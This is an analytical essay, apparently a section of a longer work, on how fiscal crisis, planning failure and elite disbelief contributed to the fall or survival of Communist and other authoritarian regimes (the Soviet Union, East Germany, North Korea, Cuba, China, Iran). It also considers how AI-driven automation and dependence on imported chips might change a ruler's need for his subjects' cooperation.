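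Even the fall in oil prices may not have been pure bad luck. Gaidar thinks the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 frightened Saudi Arabia into seeking American protection, and that this led to the change in its oil policy. The Saudis had also been losing customers to other producers by holding back their own oil, which gave them a simpler reason to change the policy.

The two explanations fit together fairly well. A halved oil price would have hurt any government that depended on oil revenue to buy food. A government with a sound budget could have borrowed for a few years while it adjusted, but the Soviet government increased its deficit during those years.

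### Eastern Europe's debts

By 1989 the Communist governments of Eastern Europe owed Western banks and governments about $90 billion. In *The Triumph of Broken Promises* (2022), Bartel traces this borrowing to a promise, made by both sides in the Cold War, that their people's living standards would rise. When growth slowed after the 1973 oil shock, both sides had to break that promise, and Western governments proved better at doing so. An unpopular Western government could lose an election without bringing down the political system, but a Communist party had no such way to take the blame and leave office.

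East Germany went into debt partly because its people could compare their lives with life in West Germany. They could watch West German television every evening, and the East German leader, Erich Honecker, tried to keep them content with housing, subsidies and consumer goods. From 1971 to 1980 the country imported far more from the West than it exported, which added to its debt.

In October 1989 Honecker's successor, Egon Krenz, asked for an honest account of the economy. Gerhard Schürer, head of the planning commission, and four colleagues delivered it to the party leadership on October 30. *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* (Schürer, Beil and colleagues, 1989) reported that East Germany's debt to the West had grown from 2 billion Valutamark (an accounting unit worth about one West German mark) in 1970 to 49 billion. Its hard-currency income covered about 35% of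 its hard-currency spending. Lenders thought interest and repayments should take no more than 25% of a country's export earnings, but East Germany's took 150%.

Schürer and colleagues calculated that just stopping the debt from growing in 1990 would require cutting living standards by 25% to 30%, which would make the country ungovernable. If East Germany stopped paying its debts, they expected the International Monetary Fund to demand privatization and an end to subsidies. They recommended asking West Germany for more loans and, to make lending more attractive, suggested telling the West Germans that closer cooperation could make the border in its existing form unnecessary before the end of the century. Someone crossed out that offer at the leadership's meeting the next day, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened.

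Krenz flew to Moscow on November 1. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation* (1989), an East German record of the meeting, Gorbachev was astonished by the figures. He said he had known nothing about the Soviet state budget either when he became leader. A few years before that, he and Ryzhkov had been ordered to study the economy, but they were told to back off when they tried to find out the full truth. Gorbachev had also once raised East Germany's debt with Honecker, who curtly denied there was a problem. Schürer had tried too, in an April 1988 letter to Honecker about the 1989 plan. Soviet and East German leaders had let their countries' finances deteriorate partly because they refused to look at them.

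Schürer's report overstated East Germany's net debt. In 1999 Germany's central bank counted foreign assets that the report had left out and put the net debt at about 20 billion. *Entstehung, Bewältigung und Folgen der Devisenverschuldung der DDR* (Volze 1999) dates the real payments crisis to 1981 and 1982. East Germany got through it with large West German loans, and afterward did whatever it took to keep paying its creditors. Volze concludes that insolvency neither triggered nor accompanied the revolution of 1989. Krenz's government may still have lost confidence because it believed the country was nearly bankrupt.

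Romania, by contrast, paid back its Western debts. Its people endured cold, darkness and rationing while the elite lived in luxury, and the regime still fell in December 1989. Other Communist leaders had watched Romania and concluded that they could not do the same, according to *When debt-ridden elites left the scene* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

### Money and the decision to use force

In *Uncivil Society* (2009), the subject of the Baltic Worlds article, the historian Stephen Kotkin argues that the East European regimes fell more because their elites had run out of options than because the opposition was strong. By the late 1980s these governments could service their old loans only by taking out new ones. They still had their police forces, but repression no longer made sense because it would do nothing about the debt. Kotkin's argument explains the timing of the collapse better than the idea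 that elites had lost their faith, because the regimes had lacked legitimacy for decades but their finances got much worse in the 1980s.

Gaidar makes a similar argument about Moscow. If Soviet troops had crushed the Polish opposition in 1989, Western governments would not have lent Gorbachev money. When Soviet forces tried to regain control of the Baltic republics in January 1991, the West indicated that Gorbachev could do as he liked but would not get the $100 billion. The leaders of the coup attempt that August could not solve this problem either. Gaidar writes that they might have found a division willing to clear the streets, but they would still have been short of grain.

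In these cases the ruler had a reason not to order soldiers to use force, because force would have cost him the money he needed. The regime could therefore fall even if the soldiers would have obeyed. The West also rewarded governments that gave way. After Poland introduced freer elections, its creditors forgave much of its debt.

But whether a lack of money stops a ruler from using force depends on the ruler. In the early 1930s Stalin exported grain to buy foreign machinery while millions of peasants starved. Gaidar thinks the Soviet system would not have lasted a month under wartime levels of rationing, though it had survived the war itself. A ruler like Stalin might have stopped paying the debts and cut rations, but Gorbachev was unwilling to. City Journal's *Collapse of an Empire*, a review of Gaidar's book, criticizes him for explaining the collapse by economic forces alone. The criticism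 is fair here, because Gorbachev's need for money does not explain why he was unwilling to let people starve.

Fiscal crisis can also make enforcers disobey, though usually not at first. In the example, the ruler still has 85 to spend after the oil price falls, and his army and police cost only 25. He can pay them in full if he spends less on everyone else. The danger grows when those who collect his taxes stop passing on the money, as the Soviet republics did. That is a form of disobedience by officials, so the three-weakness account already covers it.

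If the ruler never softened and his enforcers never refused an order, empty shops and worthless money would make his subjects miserable without removing him from power. A shortage of imports could still hurt him, because loyal soldiers need food and ammunition and obedient robots need spare parts. If the regime has to buy these abroad and cannot pay, its forces will be unable to carry out orders even though nobody disobeys. Fiscal crisis is therefore a separate weakness, but to bring down such a regime it would have to be much deeper than the one that ended the Soviet Union, which still had plenty of soldiers and weapons in 1991.

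### Income that needs few workers

AI could help a ruler with both sides of his budget. If it made repression cheaper, cutting subsidies would save him more. In the example, a ruler who had to spend 0.5 on extra policing for each unit of subsidies he cut had to abolish all 30 units to save 15. If AI surveillance reduced that extra spending to 0.1, he could save 15 by cutting 16.7 units.

AI could also give rulers income without many people's cooperation. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers gave ordinary people political rights. One explanation is that rulers needed something in return. Mass armies required willing soldiers, and wars required higher taxes, so rulers offered the vote as compensation. Most European laws giving all adults the vote came around major wars. Later, employers needed educated workers, who could bargain for more. Von Knebel argues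 that automation would weaken all these reasons for sharing power.

The argument is about how democracies arose and fits totalitarian regimes less well. Stalin obtained soldiers, taxes and educated workers without giving anyone a real vote. At least until the strikes of 1989, most Soviet workers had little bargaining power that automation could have taken away.

Oil already gives some rulers this kind of independence. A small workforce can produce much of a country's income, so whoever controls the wells does not have to persuade millions of people to pay taxes. Oil's owners also have a reason to fear democracy, because they cannot move an oil field abroad if voters decide to tax it heavily. Von Knebel mentions this as one explanation for why the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian while growing rich.

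A country that automated most of its work might resemble them. Suppose it produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. The state takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits, so it collects 18 and 8, or 26. Automation then doubles output to 200 but reduces wages to 20, leaving 180 in profits. At the same tax rates, the state gets 6 from wages and 36 from profits, or 42. Its income has risen by more than half, while the share that comes from workers has fallen from 69% to 14%.

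This ruler depends less on his people, who may now need more from him. They have lost 40 in wages, and replacing it would take almost all of his 42. To replace it and still have 26 left for everything else, he would have to take a third of profits instead of a fifth. He could easily do so if he owned the companies, but he might collect much less if private owners could move their business abroad.

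He could also give people far less than they had lost and rely on the police. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that taxes from a broad base of workers may come to matter less than control of automated infrastructure, and that governments may find mass protests easier to ignore. One reader objects that no number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population, so a government would still need people to accept its rule unless it was prepared to kill or expel everybody living there. Another reader thinks the disagreement depends on whether a government would be willing to go that far. Most would not, but totalitarian regimes have killed or deported whole populations before.

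AI income has some disadvantages that oil income lacks. Oil left in the ground will usually still be worth something in ten years, whereas an AI model loses much of its value as soon as a rival offers a better one. To earn hard currency from AI, a dictatorship would also need foreign customers willing to trust it with their data. It might gain more by using AI at home to grow food and make goods that it would otherwise import. The Soviet Union would have needed far fewer dollars if its farms could have fed its cities.

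Easy income can also lead a ruler to take on more than he can afford. Gaidar compares Soviet oil with the gold and silver that Spain brought from America in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Spain came to depend on it to maintain its empire, and later lost most of its European possessions. Soviet leaders spent part of their oil windfall on the war in Afghanistan. If a ruler built his budget on profits from AI and a foreign competitor then undercut him, he would face the same choices as the ruler whose oil had halved in price.

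### Dependence on imported chips

An automated economy needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, along with electricity and the capital to pay for both. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so most countries have to import them or rent computing power from abroad.

Rivals can restrict a regime's ability to buy or rent advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of these chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent them in data centers abroad, and members of Congress proposed restricting that as well.

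The Soviet Union depended on foreign grain in a similar way, but losing access to chips does damage more slowly. A city without grain goes hungry within weeks, while chips already installed can run for years. A regime that could buy no more of them could still watch its people with the surveillance system it had. Its economy and weapons would gradually fall behind its rivals', and it would eventually have to replace chips that failed. Gorbachev had to find the next shipment of grain, but this regime would have time to build its own factories or smuggle in what it needed.

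Chips could also become a bargaining tool, as loans were in 1989. A foreign government could offer to keep selling them if a dictator released prisoners or refrained from shooting protesters. The offer would matter most to a ruler who had automated his army and factories and could not maintain them alone. Replacing workers and soldiers who might disobey him would have made him more dependent on foreign suppliers.

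A world government would control every chip factory and have no foreign creditors, so it could not run out of hard currency. It would still have to produce enough food and power.

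## Why some regimes survived economic and fiscal disaster

A ruler who runs out of money or food is left with bad choices, but he does not always lose power. North Korea, Cuba and China each went through a disaster at least as severe as the one that preceded the Soviet collapse, and the same parties still govern all three.

### North Korea's default and famine

In the early 1970s North Korea bought machinery from Western Europe and Japan on credit, and within a few years it had stopped making most of the payments. It still has not paid for about 1,000 Volvo cars that Sweden delivered in 1974. Western banks stopped lending to North Korea, but it managed without them because the Soviet Union and China sold it oil and other goods cheaply.

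Most Soviet support ended around 1991, when Moscow began to demand hard currency. North Korean farms relied on factory-made fertilizer and electric pumps, and the country could no longer import enough fuel for either. Floods in 1995 made a poor harvest worse. The state fed people in cities through rations, which almost stopped in parts of the northeast.

Nobody knows how many people died in North Korea's famine. Goodkind and West (2001) found guesses ranging from about 200,000 to 3 million or more. Some of the highest drew on interviews with refugees, many of whom came from the worst-hit provinces. Goodkind and West combined the pattern of deaths in Mao's famine with surveys of malnourished North Korean children, and estimated 600,000 to 1 million deaths. In *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) used two censuses to reconstruct the population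 year by year and compared it with a projection without a famine. They estimated 240,000 to 420,000 famine deaths, and 600,000 to 850,000 deaths from the whole economic decline between 1993 and 2008. Their estimate is more systematic than the earlier ones, but it depends on censuses taken by a secretive government.

North Korea had about 21 million people, so the famine killed between 1% and 2% of them by the newer estimate and between 3% and 5% by the older one. Mao's famine killed between 2.5% and 7% of China's population.

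North Korea suffered severe planning failure, a severe fiscal crisis and some loss of belief at the top. In February 1997 Hwang Jang-yop, who had helped write the official doctrine of self-reliance, walked into a South Korean consulate in Beijing and defected, but no run of defections followed. Outsiders know too little about what officials told the ruler to judge how much false information contributed.

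Kim Il-sung, the regime's founder, died in July 1994, so it faced the loss of Soviet support, its first succession and the famine within about five years.

Kim Il-sung's son, Kim Jong-il, gave the army first claim on North Korea's food and money. The police punished whole families for one member's disloyalty, so an official who considered turning against Kim knew he would put his children at risk. The United States, South Korea and other countries sent millions of tons of food. The state could no longer feed its people, so the police let them trade in street markets, which official doctrine condemned.

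North Korea endured for years worse shortages than the wartime rationing that Gaidar thought would have finished the Soviet system within a month.

The regime also found new sources of hard currency that didn't require a productive economy at home. In *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, Kotkin (2026) describes how it counterfeited American $100 bills, then learned to steal from foreign central banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. It also sends soldiers and laborers abroad for a fee.

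### Cuba after 1991 and in 2026

Cuba also lost Soviet support. The Soviet Union had bought Cuban sugar at high prices and sold Cuba cheap oil, and when this trade collapsed, Cuban output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993. The Soviet economy had shrunk much less than that by the coup of August 1991.

In August 1994 crowds rioted in Havana. Fidel Castro responded by letting people leave, and more than 30,000 set out on rafts and small boats within weeks. His government had already legalized the use of dollars and some private work. It now let farmers sell part of their produce at market prices and brought in foreign hotel companies. These changes earned hard currency without giving anyone outside the Party a share of power.

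Cuba went through severe planning failure and a fiscal crisis, but Castro, who had led the revolution, was still in charge, and nobody in the Party leadership defected.

The present crisis may be worse. The power grid was already failing when the United States cut off Cuba's oil supplies in January 2026, according to AFP's *Agony in Cuba Amid Third Nationwide Blackout in Six Months* (2026). By mid-October the whole grid had collapsed eight times that year, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026), though other outlets count differently. On December 2 there were power cuts at every hour. Cubadebate's *La UNE pronostica una afectación de 1730 MW en horario pico* (2026), a state media report, forecast a shortfall of 1,730 megawatts for the following evening.

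Forecasts of the damage to Cuba's economy vary widely. The UN's economic commission for Latin America expected output to fall by 10.3% in 2026, as reported in 14ymedio's *La Cepal pronostica una caída del 10,3% de la economía cubana* (2026). The economist Pedro Monreal estimates a fall of up to 31%, according to 14ymedio's *Desde enero, la economía cubana cae al doble del ritmo registrado* (2026). If the fall reaches 31%, Cuba will have lost nearly as much output in one year as it lost in the four years after 1989.

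The government has again responded with markets, emigration and arrests. In November President Miguel Díaz-Canel said people expected his 176 reforms to bring fewer blackouts and more food, but he gave no date for relief, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026). 14ymedio's *La economía cubana cayó un 5% en 2025* (2026) reports that private firms now supply about 29% of the state's tax revenue. Nearly a million people have left in five years, according to The New York Sun's *Cuba’s Slow Collapse* (2026), and many of them might otherwise have protested. Those who stayed have protested more often, and Diario Las Américas' *Junio marca récord de protestas y represión en Cuba* describes June 2026 as a record month for both protests and repression.

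The Party was still in power in early December 2026, but it is too soon to call this a second survival. The case is also a poor test of planning failure alone, because a foreign government is deliberately withholding fuel. AP's *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy* (2026) reports a complaint by Cuba's UN ambassador that Washington demands private investment but keeps adding sanctions that prevent it. The founder is also gone, and Díaz-Canel was born in 1960, the year after the revolution.

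### China's markets and the killings of 1989

By the time Mao died in 1976, China had suffered from planning failure and false information, which had contributed to the famine. Many people had also stopped believing the Party after Lin Biao's death. But China had no fiscal crisis, since it owed foreigners very little.

China remedied the failures of central planning by reducing it. From 1978, villages began dividing collective land among families, who owed the state a fixed quota of crops and could keep or sell the rest. Grain output rose from about 305 million tons in 1978 to 407 million in 1984.

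Industrial goods had two prices, one set by the state and one by the market. Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tons to the state at 400 yuan a ton, but can sell anything above that on the market for 700. The manager earns 100 yuan on an extra ton that costs 600 to make, and won't make one that costs 800. Because the quota is fixed, producing more no longer raises his target for next year, and he can see from the market price roughly what the steel is worth elsewhere. Customers who relied on cheap steel still got the quota amount, so few of them had reason to oppose the change.

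China therefore escaped the worst of planning failure without any new technology. Some villages in Anhui province had already gone back to family farming after the famine, but Mao put a stop to it in 1962. China had lacked a leader who would allow it. Writing on Econlib, Caplan calls China "amazingly lucky" that Deng followed Mao, rather than a second fanatic. On this reading, planning failure changed the regime only when succession made change possible.

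Foreign trade and investment then made the growth much faster. Kotkin describes Deng's policy as a strategy to use the American-led order to modernize China. The United States granted Chinese goods normal trading terms in 1980, and foreign companies brought money and technology.

The Party survived but did not remain totalitarian, partly because the markets that repaired the economy weakened its control over daily life. Kotkin thinks that control over jobs, housing and schooling often gives a regime more power than its police do, and that a regime becomes totalitarian when this control is nearly complete. Under Mao, a city worker's employer was part of the state and usually provided his home. A worker who can find a private job and rent a private flat has much less to lose by refusing to denounce a colleague. The Party kept the army, the courts and the press, and Xi Jinping has since restored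 some of the control it gave up.

Reform also helped cause the next crisis. An official who could buy steel at 400 yuan a ton could resell it at 700, and people resented this. Prices rose by nearly a fifth in 1988. In the spring of 1989, huge crowds in Beijing demanded an end to corruption and a freer political system.

The leadership came close to splitting. Zhao Ziyang, the Party's general secretary, opposed martial law and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators and went to prison. Other units obeyed, and on the night of June 3–4 they killed at least several hundred people.

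Deng succeeded Mao and was softer in most respects, but he belonged to the same generation of revolutionaries and had fought in the civil war. He was 84 in the spring of 1989. The hard-liners in Moscow in 1991 had inherited their state and had much less authority over their troops.

### Regimes born in revolution

In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) argue that violent revolution explains why so many of these regimes last. Of the 355 autocracies since 1900, they identify 20 that came from a social revolution, which they define as a mass movement that violently overthrows a government from below, breaks up the old state and rapidly transforms society. The 20 include the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Vietnam, Iran and Mexico, but not Nazi Germany or Fascist Italy, where the new rulers took office legally with the help of people inside the state.

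Durability here means how long the same party, coalition or clique stays in power. Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the others. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, it would be about 1.1% a year for a revolutionary regime and 5.4% for any other. The difference remains after accounting for national income, economic growth, oil wealth and the type of regime.

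Their explanation begins with the reckless early acts of new revolutionary governments, which seize property, attack religion or try to spread revolution abroad. These acts make powerful enemies and usually lead to war. Foreign armies destroyed some of these regimes, including the Khmer Rouge and the first Taliban government. Regimes that survive the war come out of it with three advantages.

*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* argues that three advantages protect revolutionary regimes. Their leaders regard anyone who breaks ranks as a traitor, which helps prevent splits in the elite. They build a large army and police force and staff them with their own fighters, which helps prevent coups. Stalin removed 90% of his top officers in 1937 and 1938 without provoking one. Revolutionary regimes also crush the churches, landowners, parties and unions that could have organized an opposition,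 which helps prevent mass protest.

In most dictatorships the army existed before the ruler and has its own interests, but in China the army and the Party had fought their way to power together. Shared origins like these help explain why dependence on enforcers, though a real weakness, so rarely brought down a totalitarian government.

These advantages fade with time. Levitsky and Way think leaders lose their unity first, as threats recede and ambition replaces conviction. The police and informers can remain effective for much longer, but a regime probably becomes less able to shoot large crowds once its founders are gone. They cite research that found the Soviet government's use of heavy force against protests fell sharply in the mid-1960s. In Beijing in 1989, veterans of the revolution were still alive and united the leadership behind the crackdown.

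Twenty cases is a small sample, and some other condition might produce both revolutions and lasting regimes. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions usually happen in weak or collapsing states, which should make the governments that follow weaker. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't rule out causes nobody has thought of.

Revolutionary origins are also a poor predictor of which Communist regimes fell around 1990. The Soviet Union, Albania and Yugoslavia fell despite being on the list of revolutionary regimes, while North Korea and Laos survived without being on it. North Korea probably does not meet the definition because Soviet occupiers installed its first government. But the Korean War gave it much of what revolutionary wars gave the others, including an enormous army and a permanent enemy across the border.

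### Cash and ruthless successors

Kotkin lists five things that keep any authoritarian regime going, each with a weak point. The regime needs police and soldiers, but they are also the people best placed to overthrow the ruler, so the ruler sets rival agencies against each other. It needs money, which sanctions or falling prices can cut off. It tells stories about national greatness and foreign enemies, which people can compare with their own history. It controls jobs, housing and schooling, though private business can weaken that control. It also depends on an international order in which other countries sell it technology and buy its exports.

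Economic growth is not on the list. Kotkin rejects the common idea of a bargain in which people accept dictatorship in return for rising living standards, because nobody can make the ruler leave if he breaks it. He thinks a regime can survive without growth as long as it has forces willing to beat people, but it cannot survive without cash. North Korea fits this view well. On this view, planning failure threatens a ruler mainly when it leaves him unable to pay his police.

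Caplan goes further. John Alcorn, a reader of his posts, summarized him as arguing that totalitarian regimes could have kept power indefinitely, or at least much longer than they did, if successors had repressed people as ruthlessly as founders did, and Caplan did not object to the summary. Caplan also points out that Communist regimes gave people poor incentives to produce consumer goods but good ones in the sectors the rulers cared about, such as the military, the secret police and border guards, so a planned economy could fail to supply consumers and still support an effective police state.

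A ruthless successor is hard to find. Another reader, KevinDC, suggested that a dictator removes anyone nearly as ruthless as himself because they threaten him, leaving only milder candidates when he dies. A family dynasty might avoid this, since a father has less to fear from a brutal son. Caplan disagrees, arguing that inheritance selects least for people who crave power, so hereditary dictators are the most likely to give it up peacefully.

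North Korea offers some support for the idea that dynastic succession helps a regime survive. Kim Jong-il kept his father's system through the famine of the 1990s, and Kim Jong-un, who took over in December 2011, had his uncle executed two years later. But two successions in one family are weak evidence for any rule about dynasties.

Iran is a recent example of ruthlessness working in a regime that is not totalitarian. It has private business, competing factions and restricted elections, and it is on Levitsky and Way's list. In January 2026 millions protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. The government used live ammunition and brought in foreign Shia militias, whose members had fewer ties to the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian put the possible death toll at more than 30,000. Most of the men who fired would have been too young to take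 part in the revolution, or not yet born. The capacity for mass killing can evidently outlast the founding generation, at least when a government keeps recruiting people for it.

### The same party with a different regime

A ruling party may survive by giving up what made its regime totalitarian. Levitsky and Way count China as one regime since 1949, although its totalitarian period lasted only until the late 1970s, roughly 30 years. Their measure suits their question of how long rulers stay in power, but it does not show that control over people's whole lives can last as long.

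China can be counted partly among the regimes that failed, because although the Party survived, the failure of planning gave Deng a strong reason to abandon central command of the economy. Cuba has moved in the same direction in both its crises, but more slowly and with less success.

North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948 under three rulers, which makes it the hardest case for the view that totalitarian control must soften. Yet even there, the famine weakened the state's power over many families, who learned to live by trading rather than from a state job. The government has tried several times to curb this trade, and in 2009 it wiped out much of the traders' savings by replacing the currency, but it has not returned to the system it had before 1991.

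### How much each cause explains

A cause is sufficient if it always brings a regime down, and necessary if no regime falls without it. The table gives a rough judgment of how severe each cause was in the regimes that survived.

| Crisis | Planning failure | False information | Elite disbelief | Fiscal crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–61 | Severe | Severe | Limited | Mild |
| China, 1976–89 | Severe, then easing | Moderate | Widespread | Mild |
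| North Korea, 1990s | Severe | Unknown | Some | Severe |
| Cuba, 1990s | Severe | No clear role | Few open signs | Severe |
| Cuba, 2026 (unresolved) | Severe | No clear role | Unknown | Severe |

No cause in the table was enough by itself to bring down a regime. North Korea and Cuba each survived planning failure and fiscal crisis at the same time. China survived a famine that false information helped cause, and disbelief spread there for years without ending Party rule.

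Three of the causes were not necessary for collapse either. Nazi Germany fell even though it had no Soviet-style planning and could still pay its soldiers. The founders of the Khmer Rouge still believed in their doctrine when the Vietnamese army drove them out. False information is harder to rule out as a necessary cause, because nearly every fallen ruler had misjudged something. But Mao and Stalin had also misjudged things, and they died in office.

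That means each of them can at most contribute to collapse, and we can't tell how much from survivors alone. Suppose a regime normally has a 1% chance of falling in any year, and fiscal crisis raises this to 5%. A regime that spends five years in crisis still has a 77% chance of surviving, and three such regimes have a 46% chance of all surviving. The survival of three regimes is therefore compatible with a fivefold increase in annual risk.

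The cases also don't show whether a regime can survive the most extreme kind of fiscal crisis, in which it can no longer feed and pay its own police. None of these regimes reached that point. North Korea had food aid and stolen money, Cuba had tourists and later Venezuelan oil, and China had its exports.
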